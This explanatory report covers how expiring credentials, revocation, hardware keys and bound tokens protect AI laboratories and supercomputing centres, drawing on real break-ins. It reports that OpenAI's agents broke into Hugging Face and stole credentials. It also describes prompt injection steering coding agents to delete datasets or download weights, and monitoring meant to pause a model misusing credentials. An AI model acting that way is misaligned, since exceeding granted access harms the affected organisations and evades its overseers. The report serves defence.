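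The tests are small, and CyberDesserts ran its server for only five days. All of them used keys that anyone on the internet could find. A key in a home directory on a research cluster is harder to reach, because a thief has to get into the cluster first. The best evidence on that kind of theft is a series of real break-ins.

### The 2020 break-ins at European supercomputing centres

In May 2020 nearly a dozen European supercomputers went offline at about the same time, according to RWTH Aachen IT Center's *Protecting the HPC account with MFA* (2023). They included machines in Jülich, Stuttgart and Munich. ARCHER, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, was also offline. The attack had probably started months earlier. According to DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked*, the operators of NEMO, a cluster in Freiburg, thought intruders might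 have entered on 9 January with a stolen account.

The intruders spread by repeating a few steps:

1. They logged in to a cluster over SSH as a legitimate user, with a stolen credential.
2. They exploited a software flaw to get administrator rights and installed a backdoor to get those rights again later.
3. They searched the machine for private SSH keys, passwords and anything else they could use.
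4. They logged in to the next centre with what they had found.

In *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*, Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues describe how the attack affected the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which had to shut down two clusters. They write that the intruders used SSH keys without a passphrase "right away", and they found hints that the intruders also tried to crack the passphrases on other keys. Some users' laptops and some servers that submitted jobs automatically had also been broken into.

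Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so one stolen key could open the next site. Furnass (2020), in *Securely accessing remote Linux machines*, blamed the attacks partly on the keys of such researchers. The intruders found their next targets in the researchers' `known_hosts` files, which list the servers a user has visited. *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, an earlier study, had warned about this. It described a single attacker who had used `known_hosts` to get into many academic, commercial and government systems, and it found that 61.7% of the private SSH keys in its sample were unencrypted.

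Davenport (2026), who led the response at the University of Bath, gives a timeline of it in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*. A warning about ARCHER arrived late on 11 May. The next afternoon, staff found that an account with access to Bath's cluster, Balena, was involved. By the afternoon of 13 May they believed the intruders had compromised Balena, and they took it offline until 22 May. Davenport believes the attack reached Germany before Britain and probably entered Britain through ARCHER.

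Nobody has established what the intruders wanted. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure, a federation of research computing centres, linked them to cryptocurrency mining, according to Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020). But most of the systems Buchmüller and colleagues describe showed no sign of mining, and Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage.

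Expiring certificates would have made old files far less useful to a thief. Suppose a researcher keeps her private key on one cluster and uses it once a week to connect to another, with a new 12-hour certificate each time. She has a valid certificate for 12 of the 168 hours in a week, so a thief who copies her files at a random moment has about a 7% chance of getting one that works, whereas a stolen static key without a passphrase would work every time.

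But these intruders had administrator rights, and in Freiburg they may have had months. They could have waited for her next weekly login and copied the new certificate along with the key. At the speed Karlsruhe observed, a 12-hour certificate is almost as useful to an intruder as a permanent key.

Where the private key was stored would probably have mattered more than how long the certificate lasted. If the researcher keeps her key only on her laptop and turns off agent forwarding, an intruder on the first cluster finds no key that works on the second. The intruders also collected passwords, so they could still have logged in to a centre that issued certificates but accepted a password alone. Requiring a second factor with the password would have prevented this.

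Expiring certificates would therefore probably have slowed the attack and spared some centres, but they would not have contained it on their own. A more exact estimate would require knowing how many jumps relied on old keys and how many on fresh ones, which none of these accounts report.

Karlsruhe's own remedy combined key expiry with a second factor. Users can no longer add keys to `authorized_keys` themselves and must register them on a website instead. Keys for ordinary logins expire after six months and work only within an hour of the user's last login with a password and one-time code, so a thief can use a copied key only during that hour. Automated workflows get separate keys that last a month and don't need a code, but each key allows only one command, from a few network addresses.

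Certificates would also have made the clean-up easier. Duo's *stolen credentials behind supercomputing attacks* reports that the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich invalidated every user's password and SSH key. LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, said in the centre's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) that users would at first be able to log in only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., so that staff could watch the systems more closely. GWDG's *Information* shows that the computing centre in Göttingen found no sign of a break-in and asked its users to check `authorized_keys` for old entries themselves.

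The Flemish centres also found nothing suspicious, but decided to remove all existing keys. VSC gave users a week to upload new ones (*Security measures 20 May 2020*, 2020), so a stolen key could have worked there until 27 May. Twelve-hour certificates would all have expired overnight, and users would have got new ones through their usual login.

### Revocation compared with expiry

Expiry works even if nobody notices the theft, but it may take hours. Revocation can end access within minutes, but only after someone has noticed. If responders revoke a credential at time R after the theft, and R is shorter than the lifetime T, the thief has access for this long on average:

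R − R²/(2T)

The first row of the table below uses a delay of four and a half hours, the shortest that Codatus recorded before AWS restricted a leaked key.

| Response | 1-hour credential | 24-hour credential | 30-day credential | Static key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation after 4.5 hours | 30 minutes | 4 hours 5 minutes | 4 hours 29 minutes | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| Revocation after 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
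| No revocation | 30 minutes | 12 hours | 15 days | No limit |

Responding 4.5 hours after a theft does not reduce a thief's access to one-hour credentials, which have all expired by then, but it cuts access to a 24-hour credential by two thirds. The laboratory therefore depends more on noticing thefts when its credentials last longer.

Few responders can act within ten minutes. AWS usually takes 5 to 15 minutes to deliver its activity logs, according to CyberDesserts, so a thief who needs 90 seconds for the first checks finishes them before they appear in the logs. Automatic systems can be faster. ramimac's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* describes a decoy key on GitLab that triggered AWS's restrictions after 22 seconds, once its owner had turned on GitLab's secret detection. But Codatus waited up to nine hours for the same restrictions on GitHub.

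These restrictions, which AWS calls a quarantine, block some dangerous actions, but the key still works for others until its owner disables it. Many owners never do. Truffle Security found 929 working keys under quarantine, and 112 of them had a version of the quarantine policy that AWS stopped using in 2023, so AWS had flagged those keys at least three years earlier.

#### Revoking an SSH certificate

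OpenSSH servers can check a key revocation list, a file of keys and certificates that they must refuse. Suppose a thief copies Anna's private key and certificate at noon, nine hours before the certificate expires. An administrator writes the certificate's serial number in a text file, `revoke.txt`:

```
serial: 4127
```

The administrator then makes the list:

```
ssh-keygen -k -f revoked.krl -s user_ca.pub revoke.txt
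```

Each server needs a copy of the list and a `RevokedKeys` line in its configuration that gives the file's location. The server reads the list at every login, so changes take effect without a restart. A certificate with serial number zero can't be revoked by number, which is a good reason for a CA to give its certificates nonzero serial numbers.

The administrator should also add Anna's public key to the list, because the thief could otherwise use her private key with her next certificate. This blocks every certificate for that key, so Anna has to make a new key pair. An entry with her identifier, `anna@lab.example`, would block too much, because it would also apply to certificates for the new key pair.

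A revocation list has its own weaknesses. A server that is switched off when the administrator distributes the list will accept the stolen certificate when it comes back on. If a server can't read the list, it refuses every key and certificate. The list also has no effect on connections already open, so the administrator has to close those separately.

Expiry limits the first of these problems, because the forgotten server will refuse the certificate after 21:00 anyway. It also keeps the list short. The administrator can delete the entry for certificate 4127 that evening, whereas an entry for a stolen static key has to stay as long as any server might still accept it.

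#### Cutting off cloud sessions

AWS can't cancel one temporary credential by itself. Instead, an administrator can add a rule to the role that rejects every session from before a given time:

```
"Effect": "Deny",
"Action": "*",
"Resource": "*",
"Condition": { "DateLessThan": {
  "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-07T12:00:00Z" } }
```

This rule stops a thief who got credentials for the role at 11:40, but it also stops all 512 containers of the training job, because they use the same role. Their software normally fetches new credentials only when the old ones are about to expire, so some containers may be without storage for most of an hour unless someone restarts them. With 12-hour credentials, the interruption could last most of the day. Short lifetimes therefore reduce both the need for this kind of revocation and the disruption it causes.

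The rule doesn't stop a thief who has also copied the container's Kubernetes token. At 12:05 he can exchange the token for a new session, which the rule allows because it started after noon. The administrator can block such exchanges in the role's trust rule until the stolen token has expired, but the job can't renew its own credentials in the meantime. The administrator can instead wait for the token to expire, at 13:00 at the latest, and then apply the first rule again with the later time, but the thief then keeps access for up to an hour longer and the job is interrupted a second time.

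The rule has no effect on static AWS keys, because requests made with them carry no issue time. An administrator has to find and disable those keys one by one.

The order of these steps matters for people's credentials too. If the thief controls Anna's laptop, where she is still signed in to the identity provider, he may be able to get a new certificate, 4128, a minute after the administrator revokes 4127. The laboratory should therefore suspend her account and end her browser sessions first, then revoke the certificate and close her open connections.

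## What can an attacker still do when every credential expires?

Suppose the invented laboratory has deleted all its static keys. Anna logs in with a 12-hour certificate, and her jobs reach storage with one-hour credentials. An attacker can still take over a machine that keeps receiving new credentials, or steal the key that signs them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the credentials they stole included static tokens, temporary ones and signing keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials. Attackers can also exploit bugs in the software that issues credentials. Since December 2026, the laboratory has also had to consider whether the signatures themselves are safe.

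### A thief on the laptop or inside the job

Malware on Anna's laptop runs with her permissions. It can read the private key and certificate in `~/.ssh`, send commands over a connection she has already opened, and copy the browser cookies that keep her signed in to the identity provider. Her certificate expires at 21:00, but the malware can use the next one she gets in the morning. MFA doesn't prevent this, because Anna provides the second factor herself.

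An intruder inside one of the 512 containers has the same advantage, because any code that runs as the training script can read each new token as it arrives.

According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft bought a network software firm, Affirmed Networks, in 2020 and gave one of the firm's engineers a corporate login. Microsoft believes that a Chinese espionage group, Storm-0558, had already broken into the engineer's device. In 2021 the group captured an authentication token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's network as that engineer.

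Anna can make her key much harder to copy by keeping it in hardware, such as a small USB security key:

```
ssh-keygen -t ed25519-sk -O verify-required -f ~/.ssh/cluster
```

The device creates the private key and never releases it. The file on the laptop contains only a reference to the key, so a thief who copies the `.ssh` folder can't log in from another computer. Anna has to touch the device and enter a PIN for each login. The device can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it created the key, and the laboratory's CA can refuse to certify keys that lack one.

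But malware can start its own login just as Anna is about to start hers, and she may approve the wrong request because most hardware keys have no screen to show what they are signing. Malware can also use a connection that is already open without another touch. With a hardware key, the attacker has to work through Anna's laptop while it is switched on. This makes him easier to remove, because once an administrator has cleaned the laptop and ended her sessions, he has no copy of the key to log in with again.

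### Tokens bound to a key

A training job has no person present to approve a login by touching a device, and most of its tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Two internet standards can tie a token to a private key, so that an attacker who steals the token can't use it without the key.

The older method uses mutual TLS. In an ordinary HTTPS connection only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client does so too. The exchange has four steps:

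1. The job connects to the token issuer with its own certificate and proves that it has the matching private key.
2. The issuer writes a fingerprint of that certificate into the token.
3. The job opens a mutual TLS connection to the storage service and presents the token.
4. The service compares the fingerprint in the token with the certificate on the connection, and refuses the token if they differ.

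DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", puts the proof in each request instead of in the connection. The token contains a fingerprint of the job's public key, and the job signs a small extra JSON Web Token every time it asks for something. To read a checkpoint, it might sign these claims:

```
{
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://storage.example/checkpoints/step-90000",
  "iat": 1796634120,
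  "jti": "8f2c41d7",
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

Each signed proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a number the job uses only once, and a hash that links the proof to one access token. Someone who finds the access token in a log file can't sign a new proof, and the service can reject a repeated one.

Mutual TLS fails if a proxy between the job and the service decrypts the traffic, because the service is then connected to the proxy instead of the job. DPoP works through such proxies but needs a signature for every request. An intruder with a few minutes of access could also sign many DPoP proofs dated in the future and use them later from elsewhere. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a random value that the service has just issued.

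Neither method helps much if the private key is in a file next to the token, because an intruder can copy both. Temporary AWS credentials have a similar limitation. The job signs its requests with the secret key and never sends the key over the network, but an intruder inside the container can copy the whole credential and use it elsewhere. Keeping the key in a security chip would prevent copying, though an intruder could still use the chip to sign requests while he had access to the machine.

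The receiving service also has to support bound tokens, so the laboratory can't by itself introduce them at a cloud provider or an experiment tracker. If a service doesn't support them, an administrator may be able to restrict a credential to the cluster's network addresses. The thief then has to send requests from inside the cluster, where the laboratory has a better chance of noticing them.

### AI coding agents

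An AI coding agent that Anna starts in her terminal runs under her account. Unless she isolates it, it can read her cloud credentials and environment variables and log in to the cluster with her certificate. Expiry offers little protection because the agent works while her credentials are valid.

The agent needs far less access than Anna does. If she asks it to fix a data loader, it needs the code and a sample of the data, but her credentials may also let it delete the dataset or download the model weights. It might do either by mistake, or because it follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or a bug report, an attack called prompt injection. An agent can run hundreds of commands in an hour, too many for Anna to check, and the server logs would list them all under her name.

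A separate identity solves part of this. The laboratory could create an account called `anna-agent` and have its CA sign a one-hour certificate for it:

```
ssh-keygen -s user_ca -I agent-for-anna@lab.example -z 4131 \
  -n anna-agent -V +1h -O clear agent.pub
```

The `-O clear` option removes all the standard permissions, including port forwarding. The agent's cloud role could allow it to read one dataset and write to one scratch folder, with no access to checkpoints. For web services, the token exchange standard defines an `act` claim, which names whoever is acting on another's behalf. A token can name Anna as the subject and the agent as the actor, so an administrator can cut off the agent without locking Anna out.

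Giving the agent a narrow credential doesn't limit its access if the agent can still read the broad ones. The agent has to run under its own Linux account or in a container without access to Anna's home directory or the program that signs with her SSH key. It also shouldn't be able to submit Slurm jobs as Anna, because those jobs could read her files.

Even when every credential expires, an agent can gain a researcher's permissions indirectly. If it edits a training script that she then runs under her own account, the agent's code runs with her access. Someone has to review such changes before they reach a job that can read the weights.

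### Storm-0558 and a signing key from 2016

An attacker who has stolen a signing key can make credentials instead of stealing them. He chooses the name and the expiry time, so a laboratory's 12-hour limit doesn't restrict him.

In May and June 2023, two years after the intrusion through the engineer's account, Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

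Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced such keys by hand until that process caused a major outage in 2021, then stopped replacing them altogether. It also had no alerts for the age of keys in use, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

The thieves opened government mailboxes with a consumer key, which should not have worked. Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys at one address because customers had asked for a single place to look them up. But it had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds of key apart, so Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, accepted business tokens that the thieves had signed with the consumer key.

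The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, using a log available only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft invalidated the key in late June and cleared copies of related data from other systems. The group turned to phishing almost immediately, which suggests these measures worked.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It never found a dump that contained the key, and it didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. The Board concluded that Microsoft still did not know how the theft had happened.

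### Protecting the signing key

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that creates a private key and signs with it on request, but is built never to release it. If the laboratory's CA keeps its key in an HSM, an intruder on the CA server can't copy the key.

An intruder who controls the CA server can still use the HSM to sign a certificate that names every account and lasts until 2039, and take it with him, because an ordinary HSM signs whatever data the server sends. The laboratory can look for such certificates by comparing the logs of its SSH servers with the CA's own records. OpenSSH logs the serial number and identifier of each certificate it accepts, and a certificate that the CA has no record of issuing is probably forged. The intruder may be able to alter the CA's records, so the laboratory should send a copy to another machine as the CA writes them.

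Replacing the signing key regularly limits how long a stolen copy works. If the laboratory changes its key every 90 days, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. The 2016 Microsoft key worked for about seven years. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued replacing keys by hand, automated the process, or set up alerts for old keys.

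Short-lived certificates make it easier to replace the CA's key. An administrator can add the new public key to every server on Monday, start signing with the new key at 09:00 on Tuesday, and remove the old public key at 21:00, when the last 12-hour certificate signed with the old key expires. If certificates lasted a month, the servers would have to trust the old key for another month. Replacement can cause an outage if one server misses the update, as Microsoft's experience suggests, so a laboratory should practise it before an emergency.

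The laboratory can also limit the access a stolen CA key gives by running a separate CA for each zone. One could sign certificates for the login nodes, another for the servers that hold the most valuable weights, and a third for test machines. Each server would trust only its own zone's CA. A thief with the test CA's key could then forge certificates for test machines but not for the weights servers.

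Microsoft also had separate keys, but the separation failed because its software didn't enforce it. An administrator should regularly try to enter each zone with a certificate issued for another and confirm that the server refuses it. Separate CAs also don't help against an attacker who controls an identity provider they all rely on. For the weights servers, the laboratory could require a second person to approve each certificate.

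### Flaws in products that issue credentials

In June 2025, Teleport, whose software issues short-lived SSH certificates, disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-49825, severity 9.8 out of 10) that let a remote attacker bypass SSH authentication. Short certificate lifetimes didn't protect customers from this flaw, because the attacker didn't need a genuine certificate.

The following month the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Microsoft Entra ID. With a 24-hour token from his own test organisation, he could act as any user in any other organisation, including its administrators, because an old API failed to check which organisation the token came from. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign of abuse. As with Storm-0558, the service accepted a token outside the domain it was issued for.

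OpenSSH's own signing program, `ssh-keygen`, had a milder bug. It could mishandle daylight saving time when converting dates, so some certificates had an expiry time that was wrong by up to an hour, according to the release notes for version 10.6 (OpenSSH, 2026). The same release fixed a server bug in `AuthorizedPrincipalsFile`. If an administrator turned the setting off for one group of users by writing `none`, the server looked for a file called "none".

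Prompt updates are the main defence, and they have become more urgent. The OpenSSH developers have several times seen an AI tool find a security bug that another researcher then found independently. They infer that attackers can find such bugs too, and now publish fixes more often. A laboratory also needs a way to block access to its CA while it waits for a fix. People who already have certificates can keep working during the block, as long as the flaw is not in the login servers.

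### When the signature scheme is weak

All these defences assume that nobody can work out a private key from its public key. An attacker who could do that for the laboratory's CA could forge a new credential whenever he liked. An HSM would not help, because he would need only the CA's public key, which is easy to get.

Nearly all SSH certificates and cloud tokens use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could break, though nobody has built one. But on 2 December 2026 US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, but did not name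 the affected algorithms.

The best public clue is guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) for operators of national security systems. The NSA tells them to look for several algorithms, including EdDSA and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. That would include P-256 and Ed25519, the type of key that Anna uses. Valsorda also notes that the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as temporary choices.

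The inference is plausible but not certain. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't say the listed algorithms are weak, and that none of them was approved for these systems anyway. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads the guidance much as Valsorda does, and takes the continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, and that Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume RSA is affected as well.

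| Signature type | Where the laboratory may use it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Anna's key and many SSH CAs | On the NSA's list; Valsorda thinks it is probably weakened |
| ECDSA with P-256 | Hardware keys and some token issuers | The same |
| ECDSA with P-384, or RSA with 3,072 bits | SSH CAs and token issuers | Acceptable to the NSA as a temporary choice |
| ML-DSA | New SSH keys, alongside an older type | The long-term replacement, with limited support so far |

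If an attack can work out a private key but is expensive to run, the CA's key is an obvious target, because breaking it opens everyone's accounts rather than one researcher's. Replacing the CA's key often would help only if the attack took longer than the laboratory kept each key in use.

Expiry protects credentials in traffic that an attacker records now and decrypts years later, once the encryption can be broken. A static API key in that traffic may still work, but a one-hour token will have expired long before.

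### Moving to post-quantum signatures

Post-quantum algorithms rely on mathematics that cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers. The main one for signatures is ML-DSA, which the US standards agency NIST approved in 2024. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's recent research on lattices, the branch of mathematics behind ML-DSA. Anthropic and OpenAI say the undisclosed weaknesses don't affect those standards.

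OpenSSH turned on a hybrid signature type, `ssh-mldsa44-ed25519`, in version 10.6 in October 2026. It combines an ML-DSA signature with an Ed25519 one, so a forger has to break both. OpenSSH warns that keys from the earlier experimental version don't work with the new type, so users must generate new ones.

In early December, OpenSSH's developers changed the defaults in the code for future releases. rueda (2026) reports in *Cryptography changes in OpenSSH (in OpenBSD -current)* that `ssh-keygen` will make P-384 keys unless the user chooses another type. The previous default was Ed25519, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSH Adopts New Cryptographic Defaults* (2026). The developers also added a stronger hybrid of ML-DSA and P-384, with its own certificate type, but have not yet enabled it by default.

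The invented laboratory could move in stages:

1. It makes a new CA key with P-384, which older OpenSSH versions already accept, and adds the public key to every server.
2. Researchers make new P-384 keys, and the new CA signs them. Changing only the CA's key is not enough, because an attacker could work out Anna's private key from the public key in her certificate.
3. After 12 hours, the administrator removes the old CA key from every server. Until then, anyone who can forge its signature can still log in.
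4. The administrator replaces the servers' host keys and the CA that signs them.
5. Once every laptop and server supports a hybrid certificate type, the laboratory repeats these steps with it.

The last step may take a while. McDaniel notes in *A Quick Guide to Upgrading Your GitHub SSH Keys for Post-Quantum Cryptography* that Ubuntu 26.10 comes with OpenSSH 10.5 and Microsoft's latest preview for Windows is based on 10.4, so neither can make the new hybrid keys. GitHub doesn't yet list them as supported. Hardware is another obstacle, because the two types of security key that OpenSSH has long supported use P-256 and Ed25519. Anna may therefore have to choose between a key that malware can't copy and a signature type that the NSA still accepts. Since malware is the more familiar danger, she would be wise to keep the hardware key until a better one is available, unless evidence of practical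 attacks on those curves appears.

Token issuers depend even more on other organisations. AWS accepts only RSA and ECDSA signatures on a cluster's tokens, so the laboratory can't switch to ML-DSA until AWS accepts it. Until then, the laboratory can change to a longer RSA key. The issuer publishes the new public key beside the old one, starts signing with the new private key, and withdraws the old public key when the last token signed with the old key has expired. The web certificate for the issuer's address also needs replacing, because cloud providers rely on it when they fetch the public keys.

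Size is also a problem. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. A few extra kilobytes hardly matter for an SSH certificate, which is sent only once per connection, but a web token is sent with every request. In the token's text form, the signature alone would fill about 3,200 characters, and many web servers reject headers longer than about 8,000 characters.

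Before December, a laboratory could reasonably have put signatures near the end of its post-quantum plans, because a future quantum computer can't forge a login that has already happened. Matishak and Martin report that a US executive order gives federal agencies until 2031 to change the signatures on their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

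## Which AI laboratories and computing centres have made the change?

Several public computing centres now give researchers SSH certificates that last 12 or 24 hours. OpenAI has described permissions that expire, but not how long its researchers' credentials last. Published guidance is much more specific about MFA than about credential lifetimes.

### What published guidance asks for

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, drew on interviews with 31 experts and describes five security levels for AI developers. Each of the first four also refers to a stage in a model of good practice from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Microsoft reproduces the later stages in a guide for its customers. Together they ask for the following:

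| Level | Attackers it should stop | Second factor | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Usually a text message or an app | No limit given |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | A hardware key, needed again for a sensitive action after about 60 seconds | Permissions expire, with automated review |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Phishing-resistant MFA, starting to cover every account | Nobody has persistent access to the weights, and permissions need periodic renewal |
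| SL4 | Most operations by the leading state agencies | Identity checks that continue after login | Permission for one action at the time it is needed |

The last column is about permissions rather than credentials. If Anna has a permanent key and a one-week permission to read the weights, a thief who copies the key loses access to the weights when the week ends. He can still use everything else she may use, and he regains access to the weights if somebody renews her permission. If she instead has a 12-hour certificate and a permanent permission, a copied certificate stops working within 12 hours, but a thief who can also steal her next one still has access to the weights. A laboratory therefore needs time limits on both credentials and permissions. At SL1 to SL3, the closest RAND comes to a credential lifetime is an example rule that people change their passwords every several months.

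The 60-second rule at SL2 is stricter in one respect than a 12-hour certificate. It applies to direct access to the weights, to code that can access them, and to any code or configuration that affects security. Anna's morning login would not be enough for that work. An SSH key in a hardware device that she has to touch at every login comes closer to meeting the rule, but SSH doesn't require another touch during an open session.

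RAND also recommends limits that work whatever credential a thief has. One option at SL3 lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights but limits the server's output to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying the invented laboratory's one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 285 years. A credential that lasts a month would then be little more useful to the thief than one that lasts an hour, provided he has no other way to reach the weights.

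RAND offers these levels as a voluntary benchmark. A later RAND report extends them to algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model. It suggests that most leading developers might already be taking many of the lower-level measures, but such a tentative statement is weak evidence that they are.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. The first draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on weights, and GPUs to authenticate with hardware-protected keys. Its sections on access control and authentication set no credential lifetime. This is unsurprising because the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, while an administrator can shorten a certificate's lifetime in an afternoon.

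The draft would still change how a laboratory uses short-lived credentials. It air-gaps the research network, so the CA and the identity provider would have to be inside it. It also bans interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights. Researchers would use their certificates mainly on the surrounding network, and code would reach the weights only after it had been tested and signed.

NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) asks for multi-factor authentication when a user enters a research cluster or changes to another identity inside it. The user may then move between machines without another second factor. The draft says the interval before users must authenticate again is "often set to infinity", because a new login prompt could interrupt debugging or a long download, and it suggests safeguards such as a screen lock instead. It still expects administrators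 to re-authenticate as usual. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May. Like the draft, it adapts 60 security controls to research clusters.

Short-lived SSH certificates fit the draft's advice, because their expiry doesn't interrupt an open session. A centre could follow the draft with certificates that last an hour or with keys that never expire, as long as users supply a second factor when they log in.

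NIST also publishes guidelines on authentication, SP 800-63B-4, which define levels of assurance for a login. At the second level, a user must log in with two factors, and the service must offer an option that resists phishing. A six-digit code from a phone doesn't resist phishing, because a user can type it into a false login page and the attacker can pass it on. The third level requires a private key that nobody can export from its device, so an ordinary key file in `~/.ssh` doesn't qualify, even if its certificate lasts only five minutes.

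### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters that run Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with Entra ID as the identity provider. Researchers request permissions through an internal service called AccessManager. They search for the resource they need, and GPT-4 suggests roles that grant access to it, so that they don't resort to overly broad ones. Company policies determine who must approve each request. Access to storage containing model weights needs approval from more than one person.

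OpenAI says it already ends permission to use sensitive resources after a set period unless somebody renews it, which resembles what RAND asks for at SL3. But it doesn't give the period, mention SSH certificates, or say how long a researcher's login lasts or whether training jobs use federation. It describes keeping credentials and other secrets in key management services, which suggests that some stored secrets remained in 2024. The company deliberately withholds details of how it detects intruders, and it may have left out credential lifetimes for the same reason.

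Two years later, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced further changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges, which are permissions that a person or program holds all the time. Some of these had evidently remained after the company introduced AccessManager. OpenAI had only started to apply its stronger requirements, and in August many workloads were still paused until they could meet them. It again gave no credential lifetimes.

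OpenAI also described a faster way to stop a model that misuses a credential. It aims for its monitoring system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A paused model can't use a stolen credential, even one that is still valid, unless it has already sent a copy elsewhere.

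Anthropic supports workload identity federation for its customers, but this doesn't show how the company's own researchers or training jobs authenticate. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that an acknowledgement does not necessarily mean endorsement. Their contributions also don't show that either company meets the draft's requirements.

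### How Isambard-AI controls access

The login system of Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer in Bristol, is much better documented. In *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024) explain how they built it. Their first design principle was that all access should depend on short-lived tokens tied to a person's role.

A researcher such as Anna would get access as follows:

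1. A project leader invites her by email. Without an invitation she can't register, even if her university confirms who she is.
2. She signs in through MyAccessID, a service that connects research facilities to universities' identity providers, and chooses a Linux username.
3. She runs a certificate program on her laptop and gives it her public key. The program sends her to a login page in her browser.
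4. An identity broker, which passes logins from her university to Isambard's services, confirms who she is. The project portal checks that she still has access and supplies a list of her Linux accounts.
5. The CA signs a certificate that contains the list. The program can also add a short name for each project to her SSH settings, so that she can type something like `ssh vision.example.cluster`.

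Each researcher has a separate Linux account for every project, but one certificate gives access to all of that researcher's accounts. If Anna works on two projects, `vision` and `speech`, a program she runs in one account cannot normally read private files in the other. However, a thief with her private key and certificate could log in to both accounts.

Anna loses her authorisation for a project when it ends or its leader removes her. If she leaves her university and it closes her account, she can no longer sign in to get a certificate.

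#### The jump host and the kill switch

Anna's SSH connection first reaches a jump host, a machine that only passes connections on to the login nodes. Her SSH program handles this step automatically. The jump host is the only machine at the site that accepts connections directly from the internet, and it has only the software it needs for this task. Several identical copies share the work, so staff can install security updates without interrupting the service, which is valuable now that OpenSSH publishes security fixes more often.

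The centre can also use the jump host to cut off a user immediately. People outside the Isambard team can operate what Alam and colleagues call a "kill switch", which blocks a suspect user and ends their connections. In an extreme case they can shut down the whole jump host service. Every user's SSH connection passes through the jump host, so the kill switch also ends connections that have outlasted their certificates. The switch would probably not stop a job the user had already submitted.

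Researchers who use notebooks in a browser sign in to the same identity broker, which issues a short-lived token for the notebook service. This route has its own kill switch. The 20 or so administrators have separate accounts with hardware keys and connect through a private network. None of them has administrator rights over the whole system. An outside security company monitors the logs day and night.

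#### What its builders would improve

Alam and colleagues found that dividing the system into many zones can be confusing, and they expect difficulties as they add services and users. The private network for administrators uses Tailscale, a commercial product that few supercomputing centres have adopted, so integrating it with their usual tools may take extra work. Encryption is less common on a supercomputer's fast internal network and shared file systems than in its login system.

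The builders were also unhappy about depending on a federation that covers only research institutions. People from companies and government, including the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had to use an "Identity Provider of Last Resort" that the Isambard team manages. It isn't linked to their employers' identity providers. If one of these users changes jobs, closing her work account doesn't end her access to the supercomputer, so somebody has to tell the Isambard team.

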